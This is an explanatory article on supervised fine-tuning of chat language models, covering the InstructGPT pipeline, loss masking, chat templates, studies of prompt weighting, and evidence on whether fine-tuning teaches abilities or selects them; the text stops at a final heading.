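# Supervised fine-tuning on conversations before preference training in chat language models

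## How a text predictor is made into a chat assistant

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have gone through several kinds of training. Developers first train a neural network to predict text, most of it from the web. This is called pre-training, and it produces a base model. They then train the base model on example conversations, called demonstrations, in which the assistant's turns show the behaviour they want. This is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The model then usually goes through preference optimisation, where it learns from judgements that one answer is better than another.

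A base model has already been trained on a great deal of web text, but it still needs SFT before it will reliably answer a question, because a likely continuation of a question need not be an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Many web pages, such as quizzes and worksheets, list questions in this way, so more questions are a good prediction even though they don't help someone who wants to know the capital.

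Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave another example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Fortune (2022) reported that, given the same prompt, GPT-3 might well start writing similar phrases instead. Leike attributed this to GPT-3 continuing a prompt as if it were text on a random webpage.

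Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, print samples from GPT-3, a base model, and InstructGPT, the assistant that OpenAI built from it. One prompt asked for a shopping list and then gave a recipe for stuffed zucchini that broke off after the cheese went on top. GPT-3 supplied the missing last step, which was to bake the dish uncovered at 350 degrees for 20 to 25 minutes. InstructGPT also began with the baking time, but then listed the ingredients. The researchers picked this prompt and four others from a set of 15 to show a range of tasks, but did not hand-pick the answers. A base model doesn't always fail this way. GPT-3's printed response to a question about the purpose of a list in some code was a set of multiple-choice options, but the researchers note that it answers that question about half the time.

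### Terms for describing what a model does

A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes: a word, a piece of a word or a single character. "Unhelpful" might be two tokens, "un" and "helpful". In next-token prediction the model takes the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that could follow. To produce text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

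P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after "The capital of France is", and then gives a full stop a probability of 0.5. The ending "Paris." has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

A model also gives probabilities to whole answers, so researchers often treat it as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. For the France question, a base model's policy might put 30% on answers that name Paris and 50% on further quiz questions. A good assistant's policy would put nearly all the probability on answers that name Paris. Much of the debate about SFT is over how it shifts this probability.

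Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over next tokens. Two equally likely tokens give one bit of entropy and four give two bits, while a near-certain token gives almost none. This spread matters when the model gets several attempts at a problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, a single sample will probably be wrong, but ten independent samples have a 65% chance of including a correct answer. A model with a low pass@1 can therefore still find correct answers when sampled repeatedly.

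KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. To compute it, we draw answers from the new model, divide each answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the old one, and average the logarithms of these ratios. If a model used to split evenly between two answers and now always gives the first, the KL divergence is one bit.

On-policy training data consists of answers sampled from the model being trained, such as its own attempts at a maths problem. Off-policy data comes from people or other models, such as a textbook's solution to the same problem. Lambert points out that people who work on preference training use "on-policy" more loosely, to include answers from the SFT model even after further training has begun to change it.

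A reward model is a language model with its final layer replaced so that it outputs a single score for an answer. Developers train it on people's comparisons of answers. The difference between two answers' scores determines the probability that a person would prefer one to the other. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each, and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance for the higher-scoring answer.

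### The three steps of InstructGPT

InstructGPT set the pattern for combining these steps. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, treats InstructGPT's three stages as the standard recipe of 2022 and 2023, before developers added more. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

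Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers. Most of the project's prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. Of the customers' prompts, 45.6% were requests to generate text and only 8.4% were chat, so the model whose training became the usual recipe for chat assistants learned mostly from single instructions.

For supervised fine-tuning, labellers wrote demonstration answers to 12,725 training prompts. They also wrote 11,295 of the prompts themselves, because at the start hardly anyone sent instructions to GPT-3. The total somewhat overstates the variety of the prompts, since the team made several from one instruction by changing the worked examples that went with it. Half the answers to labeller-written prompts were 18 tokens or shorter. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations for 16 passes, although the loss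 on held-out examples rose after the first.

**The reward model.** For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers, most of them written by SFT models. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. For each pair the training loss was

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the score, x the prompt, y₁ the preferred answer, y₂ the other one, and σ the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer pulls ahead. Labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the scores stand for a rough majority taste among a small group of people.

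The final step, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human labels. The model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This was repeated 256,000 times, so each prompt came up about eight times. The answers were on-policy, meaning that the model being trained wrote them, unlike the labellers' demonstrations.

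A reward model makes mistakes, and a policy trained hard against it will drift towards answers that score well because of those mistakes. To limit this, the team subtracted from the reward a KL penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model. They also mixed in ordinary pre-training text, because reinforcement learning had lowered GPT-3's results on several standard language tests. They call the version trained with this mixture InstructGPT.

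### How labellers ranked the results

Labellers compared the models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They ranked plain GPT-3 last. GPT-3 with a written prompt did much better, the SFT model did better still, and the models trained with reinforcement learning did best. The written prompt was a short series of examples placed before the instruction, chosen through a contest in which two authors each spent an hour looking for good prompts. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, ranked the models similarly.

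In the best-known results, for the largest model (175 billion parameters), labellers preferred the final InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the written prompt 71 ± 4% of the time. These figures do not isolate the effect of SFT, because the final model had gone through both SFT and reinforcement learning, while GPT-3 had gone through neither.

GPT-3 with SFT alone ranked above GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, which suggests that the demonstrations did something that a few examples in the prompt could not. The kind of demonstration also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using roughly a million examples from each. Labellers rated the results about level with prompted GPT-3 and below the model trained on the 13,000 demonstrations. The researchers' explanation was that the public collections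 favoured tasks that are easy to mark automatically, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing.

The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to measure. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model in 73% of comparisons, but InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from a different SFT model, which the team had trained for two passes instead of 16 and with 10% pre-training text mixed in. Some of the gap could come from that difference, and there is no way to tell from the ratings how much.

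### Two later ways of training on feedback

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train the policy directly on pairs of answers. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger when the model favours the rejected answer more than the reference model does. The method needs much less computation because it does not sample new answers during training. It still relies on SFT. They use the SFT model as the reference, and where none is available they make one by fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

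Verifiable-reward reinforcement learning replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20. A few lines of code extract the final number from the response, and the reward is 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the checker can run the model's code against known inputs and outputs. The method suits mathematics and code but is less useful for a request to explain opportunity cost, where someone has to judge whether the explanation is clear. Much of the recent research on how SFT affects later training uses checkable problems, so its results may not carry over to conversation.

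### Three questions about SFT

OpenAI suggested in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that its training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. Its reason was that the whole procedure used less than 2% of the computing and data of pre-training. SFT alone used about 0.13% of the computing. Such a small amount of computing makes it plausible that SFT teaches a model little that is new, but doesn't prove it. Testing the idea requires comparing what a model can do before and after SFT.

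Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and pre-training both use next-token prediction, so they must differ in the training text, in which tokens count toward the loss, and in details such as the size of each update.

SFT also affects the training stages that follow it. In InstructGPT, SFT models wrote most of the answers that labellers compared. An SFT model was also the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference used to limit how far that training changed the model. A fault in the demonstrations could therefore reach the final model by several routes, unless later training corrects it.

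## How training on conversations differs from pre-training

Pre-training and SFT measure a model's errors in the same way. For each token in the text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A token with a probability near 1 adds almost nothing, and a token with a very low probability adds a lot. In pre-training, developers average this over all T tokens of a text:

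L = −(1/T) × Σ log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_t₋₁)

In SFT they add a loss mask, m, which is 1 for tokens that the assistant should learn to write and 0 for all the others:

L = −(1/M) × Σ m_t × log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_t₋₁)

Here M is the number of tokens with a mask of 1. If the mask is 1 everywhere, the two formulas are the same.

Suppose the assistant's answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to 2.30, so the mean loss is 0.77. The loss leaves out the tokens in the user's question, however badly the model predicts them.

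Recent training runs follow this pattern. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a rerun of the later training stages of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its settings list cross-entropy (the technical name for this loss) plus a small extra term for a late phase of next-token training, and "cross-entropy on assistant tokens" for SFT.

Tokens with a mask of 0 stay in the model's input, so every probability in the answer still depends on the user's question. Pre-training and SFT differ in the kind of text that comes before each prediction. In pre-training, "Paris" might follow half an encyclopaedia article or a list of railway stations, whereas in SFT it follows a question and a marker showing that the assistant speaks next.

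### Chat templates

A language model reads a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, so developers use a chat template to add fixed markers that show where one speaker stops and another starts. These markers differ between models. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook *RLHF Book*, lists three usual roles: system, user and assistant. The user and assistant take turns, and an optional system message at the start gives the assistant background or instructions, such as today's date or an order to talk like a pirate.

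Take a conversation in which a user asks for two capitals. The model receives the following sequence, with the tokens that count towards the loss in bold:

A conversation with two questions can be written as a user marker, "What is the capital of France?", an end-of-turn marker, an assistant marker, **"Paris."**, **an end-of-turn marker**, a user marker, "And of Germany?", an end-of-turn marker, an assistant marker, **"Berlin."**, and **an end-of-turn marker**. Only the parts in bold count toward the training loss.

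The marker that opens the assistant's turn doesn't count toward the loss, because the model never has to write it. In the finished assistant, the chat program adds this marker after the user's message and the model continues from there. The end-of-turn marker after an answer counts because the model has to produce it to stop. Without training on that marker, a model might answer the question about France and then write the user's next question, about Germany.

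Many base models already have a token that marks the end of a document. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMa model on 1,000 examples. They added a new end-of-turn token instead of reusing the existing one, which might have picked up another meaning in pre-training. A model learns these conventions quickly. In an exercise in the RLHF Book, a base model with a billion parameters at first rambles, repeats the prompt and writes malformed role markers. After a few hundred updates, it gives short answers and stops.

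The mask determines whose turns the model learns to write. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained a model on conversations between people and chatbots with the usual mask reversed, so that only the user's turns and their end markers counted toward the loss. This produced a simulated user instead of an assistant. The paper also added a special token for the simulated user to write when it had finished with the conversation.

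### Every answer or only the last

A long conversation contains several answers, and developers can compute the training loss on all of them or only the final one. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with one version trained each way. The developers computed the loss on every assistant turn for the version that answers directly, but only on the last turn and its reasoning for the version that reasons first. For the reasoning version, they made up to five training examples from each conversation, each ending at a different answer, so that most of the answers were still used as targets.

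For ordinary answers, splitting a conversation this way trains the model on the same tokens as counting every turn together, because each prediction depends only on earlier tokens. The choice matters more when developers keep one example per conversation. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong date, the user objects and the assistant corrects it. Counting every turn also trains the model to give the wrong date, while counting only the last turn leaves the mistake as context for the correction. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of dialogue between characters with written biographies, uses the last-turn loss and keeps the biographies and earlier turns as context.

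### Counting the user's tokens

Most developers mask the user's turns. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons: the assistant's job is to answer questions rather than predict them, and training on prompts wastes effort and may lead the model to memorise them. Long prompts could also make up most of the loss. If six user tokens with a probability of 0.1 each came before the three-token answer above, and all nine tokens counted equally, the user's tokens would account for 86% of the total loss.

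These arguments are reasonable, but experiments only partly support them. Until January 2024, OpenAI's fine-tuning service let customers choose how much the prompt counted in training. The default was 1% of the weight of the answer, and the documentation said that weighting the prompt could make training more stable when answers were short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, then tested prompt weighting in 60 training runs, using two LLaMA models, three datasets and ten prompt weights between 0 and 1.

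The prompt weight affected results for the dataset with short answers. Huerta-Enochian and Ko made this dataset by reversing examples, so that the model read an answer and had to guess the question. Its answers averaged 15 tokens and its prompts about 180. On two tests of long-form writing, raising the prompt weight improved results by up to about 20 percentage points. On multiple-choice questions and some short-answer tests, a small weight worked best, but the gains were under two points. For the two datasets with longer answers, they found no significant effect, although their statistical model fitted those results poorly.

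Small prompt weights made the training loss fluctuate more, which contradicts OpenAI's explanation. Huerta-Enochian and Ko suggest instead that including the prompt in the loss reduces overfitting. Models trained with little or no weight on the prompts could reproduce most of the short answers in their training data, and higher weights reduced this. They ran each setting only once, and a dataset of reversed questions is an unusual substitute for chat data, but they saw a similar pattern when they reversed two other datasets.

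Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, also found that the benefit depends on the data. They counted every token except the template markers in the loss, and saw the largest gains with long prompts and short answers, or with few examples. They tested Llama 2 on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. On one dataset with long prompts and short answers, Llama 2's win rate rose from 4.4% to 9.8%. On LIMA's data, which has long answers, it barely changed, from 33.1% to 32.9%.

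Their results on 18 academic tasks also improved for all seven datasets in the main comparison. But Llama 2 without fine-tuning scored higher on these tasks than every fine-tuned version except the one trained on LIMA's data. Counting the prompt in the loss therefore seems mainly to have reduced the damage from fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues do not recommend it as a general replacement for the usual loss.

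Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*. They varied the weights of both the prompt and the answer in the loss, and trained five base models on three datasets with 35 combinations of weights, for a total of 525 models. They averaged the results on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and conversation. The usual loss, which counts only the answers, was not the best choice for any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. Weighting the prompt and answer equally was best for one. The best combination scored 6.55% higher than the usual loss on average.

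This figure probably overstates what a developer would gain. With 35 combinations, at least one is likely to beat the usual setting by luck, and in more than half of the pairings the gain was below 3%. The best weights also varied between models, datasets and benchmarks, so no single setting is better for all of them. The runs with DPO offer a somewhat fairer comparison. The models that had scored best before DPO scored 2.44% higher after it than models first trained with the usual loss.

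The studies disagree about when the prompt should count toward the loss. Chatterjee and colleagues found that higher prompt weights went with longer answers relative to the prompt, the opposite of the other two results, but three datasets are weak evidence. They also found that fine-tuning on the prompts alone, with no loss on any answer, often made a base model better at following instructions. After training with the usual loss, most of their models were worse at predicting prompts than the base model, while the average probability of the reference answers had hardly changed.

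The case for counting the user's tokens in the loss is strongest when answers are short or examples are few. For chat data with long answers, developers don't seem to lose much by masking the user's tokens.

### The amount of data and the size of the updates

Pre-training and SFT differ much more in scale than in the loss. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The SFT set for the smaller reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, has 2.27 million examples. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the report on a related model, lists 45.4 billion tokens of SFT for Olmo 3 Think and 3.4 billion for its own Instruct model, which answers without reasoning first.

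| Training data | Examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pre-training | | up to 5.9 trillion |
| Olmo 3 Think, SFT | 2.27 million | 45.4 billion |
| Olmo Hybrid Instruct, SFT | 2.15 million | 3.4 billion |
| LIMA, SFT | 1,000 | 750,000 |

Olmo 3's pre-training used about 130 times as many tokens as SFT for the reasoning model, and nearly eight million times as many as LIMA's whole training set. The gap was similar for SmolLM3, which was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training and 37.5 billion during it, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). SFT totals can overstate how much text the model learns to write. The Olmo Hybrid figures, for example, include masked tokens such as the prompts.

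Modern SFT sets are also not mostly conversation. About 72% of the examples for the smaller Olmo 3 Think model are mathematics, science or code. The two collections of chat prompts, WildChat and OpenAssistant, supply about 90,000 examples, or 4%. Other language models generated many of the answers, whereas hired labellers wrote InstructGPT's. Results from a set like this may be better evidence about solving problems than about talking to people.

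Developers also update the model more cautiously in SFT. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters, is a tenth to a hundredth of the pre-training rate, according to the RLHF Book. OLMo 2's peak rate fell thirtyfold, from 0.0003 to 0.00001, and Mellum 2's fell tenfold. Smaller steps help preserve what the model learned in pre-training while it adapts to a much narrower set of texts. The batches are also smaller: each update for the smaller OLMo 2 model used about four million tokens in pre-training and 256 prompts with their answers in SFT.

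Developers often go through SFT data several times. The Olmo 3 models were trained for two passes, Mellum 2 for three, LIMA for 15 and InstructGPT's SFT models for 16. With so many repeats, a model can start to memorise its examples.

### Why held-out loss is a poor guide

Developers usually check for memorisation by measuring the loss on examples kept out of training. If this held-out loss rises while the training loss falls, the model is overfitting. Developers normally stop training at that point, but in SFT this can be the wrong decision.

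InstructGPT's SFT models overfitted after the first of their 16 passes over the training data, but Ouyang and colleagues found that further passes improved both reward model scores and human ratings. They chose the final SFT model by its reward model score rather than its loss on held-out data.

Zhou and colleagues saw the same thing with LIMA. As training went on, the model's perplexity on 2,000 held-out examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange got worse, while ChatGPT graded its answers as more helpful. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 0.77 gives a perplexity of about 2.2, as if the model were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens at each step. The team chose versions by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes through the training data, using 50 test prompts.

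A better held-out loss does not guarantee better answers either. When Shi and colleagues trained on LIMA's data and included the prompts as well as the answers in the training loss, the loss on answers from a different dataset fell from 1.32 to 1.17, but the model's win rate on AlpacaEval stayed at about 33%.

The mismatch arises partly because the loss compares the model with a single reference answer, while most questions have many good answers. Suppose a model gives the reference answer a probability of 0.2, other good answers 0.3 and bad answers 0.5. After more training, it gives the reference answer 0.05, other good answers 0.9 and bad answers 0.05. It now answers well 95% of the time instead of 50%, but the loss on the reference answer has risen from 1.6 to 3.0.

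The loss also rises sharply when the model is confident and the reference uses an unexpected word. For example, more training might raise the probability of nine tokens in a ten-token answer from 0.6 to 0.7 and lower that of the tenth from 0.1 to 0.01. The nine improvements reduce the total loss by 1.4, but the tenth token adds 2.3, so the average loss rises even though the model predicts nearly every token better. If the tenth token was one of several suitable adjectives, a reader would not notice any harm.

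A third reason is that the model doesn't generate any text when held-out loss is measured. At each point, the test program gives the model the reference answer so far and scores its prediction of the next token. In real use, the model continues from its own words. A model that starts its answers badly and never recovers could still have a low loss, because in the test it always continues from the reference answer instead of its own mistakes.

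Neither the InstructGPT paper nor the LIMA paper tested which of these causes was responsible, and LIMA's result has another possible explanation. The LIMA paper measured perplexity only on Stack Exchange answers, but the model also trained on how-to articles, short stories and answers written by the researchers. It could have become worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers partly because it was learning a different style.

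Overfitting can still do harm. Shi and colleagues found that fine-tuned models sometimes did worse on academic tasks, with larger drops on some datasets than on others. A developer who ignored held-out loss and looked only at chat quality could miss this. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues limited training to two passes to avoid overfitting, compared versions on a wide set of benchmarks, and then tried the best ones on "vibe-test" questions. Their final SFT model was a weighted average of two versions trained with different learning rates.

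### Continued pre-training and academic tasks

In continued pre-training, developers train a base model on more ordinary text about a subject, such as medical articles, and compute the loss on every token. The model becomes better at predicting medical articles, but it may still continue a patient's question instead of answering it.

Continued pre-training can be hard to distinguish from SFT. Chatterjee and colleagues describe Shi and colleagues' method as a form of continued pre-training because it includes the instructions in the loss as well as the answers. Developers may also mix instructions into the later part of pre-training, as they did for Olmo 3. Including the prompts in the loss often makes only a modest difference, so SFT and continued pre-training probably differ mostly in the text and its format rather than in the loss mask.

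Fine-tuning on academic tasks uses different examples from conversation SFT. FLAN and T0 are collections of existing language datasets with instructions added in plain words. A typical example might ask the model whether a film review is positive, with a one-word answer.

Ouyang and colleagues compared models trained on these collections with an SFT model trained on their own demonstrations. The public data had roughly 80 times as many examples, and the team picked the version of each model that scored best with their reward model. Even so, labellers preferred the FLAN model's answers to the SFT model's in only 29.8% of comparisons, and the T0 model's in 26.8%.

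The public datasets differed greatly from customers' requests. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of those requests, and open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57%. The team also thought that public datasets lacked the variety of real requests. The test favoured the team's own data to some extent, because its prompts came from the same service as many of the demonstrations. A test using film reviews and exam questions might well have favoured the public datasets.

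The comparison is good evidence that training examples should resemble the intended use, and that having many more examples doesn't make up for a poor match. Academic tasks may still help train an assistant. Ouyang and colleagues thought the most versatile model would learn from both kinds of data, and later datasets have combined them. Tülu 2, one of the datasets Chatterjee and colleagues used, mixes FLAN tasks with conversations from OpenAssistant and answers written by GPT-4.

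## Whether conversation training teaches abilities or selects them

A base model answers questions much more reliably after SFT. SFT might have taught the model this ability, or the model might already have had it. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the second view a "dominant perspective".

The best-known version of the view that conversation training selects abilities is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues put forward in the LIMA paper. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, by which they mean SFT and preference training together, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A subdistribution of formats is a small part of the range of text that a base model can write. The web contains quizzes, arguments,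 advertisements and helpful answers, and on this view SFT makes the model stick to helpful answers.

According to the hypothesis, the base model already has the abilities that people see in the finished assistant, and a few examples are enough to bring them out, so SFT selects among those abilities rather than teaching new ones.

The premise about few examples is easier to test, but it can't show on its own whether training teaches abilities or selects them. A thousand examples could teach a model some new facts, and an ability already present in the base model could take a hundred thousand examples to bring out.

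### How to tell selection from teaching

Suppose a base model answers 20% of the questions people ask it, and 70% of those answers are right, so it answers 14% of all the questions correctly. After SFT, it answers 98% of them. If SFT has only selected an ability the model already had, 70% of its answers would still be right, and it would answer 69% of all the questions correctly. Users would see almost five times as many correct answers, even though SFT had taught the model nothing new about the subject. If SFT has taught it something about the subject, more than 70% of its answers should be right.

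A rise from 70% doesn't prove that training taught the model an ability, though. The base model might work through a third of the problems and get 90% of those right, and answer the rest at once and get 60% of those right, which averages to 70%. Training on worked solutions could then raise the average to 90% just by making the model work through every problem, without making it any better at doing so.

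Sampling the base model repeatedly is a better test. If it solves a problem in several of 100 attempts, SFT could have selected the solution, but if it never does, SFT more likely taught it.

### Very small training sets

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the largest LLaMa model, with 65 billion parameters, on their 1,000 examples to make LIMA. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of leading assistants of April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons with LIMA.

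More data did not seem to help. The workers tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 examples. The team also fine-tuned a smaller model on increasingly large samples of Stack Exchange answers, and ChatGPT's ratings of the smaller model's helpfulness stayed level as the sample grew 16-fold.

The dialogue test is stronger evidence. None of LIMA's 1,000 examples had more than one exchange, and in six of ten live conversations the model stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. The team then added 30 multi-turn conversations to the data, fine-tuned the base model again and repeated the ten live conversations from the same prompts. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

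Ten chats are a small sample, and the researchers graded the replies themselves. Still, 30 conversations can hardly teach a model from scratch how to refer back to earlier messages on any subject. LLaMa more likely learned this in pre-training and needed a few examples to do it as an assistant.

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned base models on LIMA's answers without the questions, so training could show a model what good answers look like but not which question each one answers. They used AlpacaEval to compare each model with one given ordinary SFT on LIMA's questions and answers. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Llama 2 won 2.4% of comparisons before fine-tuning and 43.3% after training on answers alone. For OLMo, an earlier model from the makers of Olmo 3, the win rate rose from 4.7% to 43.7%.

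The models must already have had some ability to match answers to questions. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by comparing the probability each model gave to a question's own answer with the probability it gave to an answer to some other question. The Llama 2 base model gave the matching answer the higher probability in 80.4% of cases, and the version after ordinary SFT did so in 77.4%. A base model asked for a tiramisu recipe therefore usually gives a higher probability to a tiramisu recipe than to directions for changing a tyre. It fails to answer because it gives an even higher probability to something else, such as a list of further requests.

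Training on good general answers was not necessary either. Llama 2 won 22.9% of comparisons after fine-tuning only on poems and 23.7% after fine-tuning only on school maths problems. When asked how the US states got their names, these models replied in ordinary prose. But after fine-tuning on chess games, the model won only 2.1% of comparisons, and almost all its answers were chess games. The researchers suspect this was partly because chess games begin so predictably.

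One objection is that the base models might have seen instructions and answers in pre-training. Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo because its developers had not deliberately added any to its pre-training data.

### Prompts in place of fine-tuning

If the base model already has the abilities, a good prompt should bring them out without changing its parameters. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, wrote a 1,011-token prompt with general instructions for an assistant and three example answers. The examples followed the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary.

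They tested it on 1,000 requests. GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary requests for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and ChatGPT graded the answers to 200 harmful requests for safety. The table gives the average scores out of 5.

| Base model | With a plain template | With the three-example prompt | Developer's fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
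| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The prompt did better than fine-tuning for the two stronger base models. It could also preserve knowledge that fine-tuning damaged. Mistral's fine-tuned version wrongly answered that Facebook's parent company had not changed its name, while the base model with the prompt gave the new name. But Lin and colleagues think that coding, mathematics and work as an agent may still need fine-tuning.

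Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried the same prompt on more models and got less favourable results. They used MT-Bench, which asks a question and then a follow-up, and scores each answer out of 10. On the first question, the base version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 6.84 with the prompt, and Meta's fine-tuned version scored 8.29. On the follow-up, the scores were 4.65 and 7.42. Of the nine pairs of base and fine-tuned models, the prompted base model scored lower on the follow-up in all nine and on the first question in seven.

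Meta's version had also gone through preference training, so this comparison is weak evidence about SFT. Zhao and colleagues compared prompting and SFT more fairly by using the same examples for both, from 3 up to 4,000 of them. When the examples were good, the two methods scored almost the same on the first question. SFT did clearly better on the follow-up, where prompting with examples made the base model do worse than it did with none.

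This weakness arose partly because each example had only one exchange. Adding a second exchange to the three examples in the original prompt raised Llama 3.1's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. As with LIMA, a small number of conversations improved the model's ability to continue a conversation.

Zhao and colleagues also found that much of the prompt's success came from the method of choosing tokens. When the program always took the most probable token and discouraged repetition, a Mistral base model scored 6.61 on the first question with no examples, compared with 7.00 with the prompt. With more random choices, the base model's answers got much worse, while the fine-tuned version's answers hardly changed. The base model's most likely answer was often acceptable, but the model also gave bad answers a lot of probability. Fine-tuning removed much of that probability, as we would expect if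 it selects abilities the model already has.

Hewitt and colleagues got part of the same effect without any training, by applying three hand-written rules to Llama 2. The rules made the model more likely to stop as its answer grew longer, discouraged tokens it had already used, and raised or lowered the probability of 15 particular tokens. Llama 2's win rate against the SFT model rose from 2.4% to 24.4%, which is still too low for the rules to replace SFT. But the rules contain no facts about history or cooking, so any such knowledge in the better answers came from the base model.

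### How much of an answer changes

Lin and colleagues measured how often fine-tuned and base models choose the same token. They had Llama 2's chat version write answers to questions. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked it first in 77.7% of positions and in the top three in 92.2%. The models differed mostly near the start of answers, often on words such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or in safety warnings. Two models trained with SFT alone showed a similar pattern.

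This suggests that SFT changes style more than content, but the percentage overstates how similar the models are. As with held-out loss, the base model never has to continue from its own words. The percentage also counts every token equally, although some matter much more than others. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but the other 5% could be very hard to get right.

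*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) includes a maths problem in which one token changes the answer. A customer buys three kinds of pastry for $204, $160 and $330. Llama 2's chat version correctly gave the total as $694. When the base model was given the chat model's correct working up to the first digit of the total, its most likely next token was 8 instead of 6, an error of $200.

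Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of the difference between the two models is superficial. A language model passes text through many layers, and a final layer turns the result into probabilities for the next token. They trained only this final layer of the base model to imitate the chat model's probabilities. They counted whatever the base model gained this way as superficial, because the earlier layers, which relate the tokens to each other, stayed the same.

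The change was enough to match the chat model on tests of harmful and toxic answers. On average, it also produced 78% of the chat model's improvement in truthfulness and 58% of its improvement on school maths problems. For the 7-billion-parameter model, maths accuracy rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model.

The rise to 14.0% resembles the example of a model that improves by working through more problems. With the new final layer, the base model set out its steps in order, as the chat model did, and so reached more correct answers. It still made arithmetic mistakes, including a total of $894 for the pastries. Chen and colleagues conclude that the rest of the improvement depends on reasoning and on combining information from different parts of the text.

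The remaining gap doesn't show that SFT taught the model to reason. Llama 2's chat version went through both SFT and reinforcement learning, and either could have caused the gap. The base model could also have the ability in its earlier layers, in a form that the final layer can't use.

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 SFT models and found that improvements correlated most strongly with changes in the middle layers. Chen and colleagues kept those layers fixed, so their method may have missed much of what SFT normally does, whether that is teaching or selecting.

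### Style mistaken for ability

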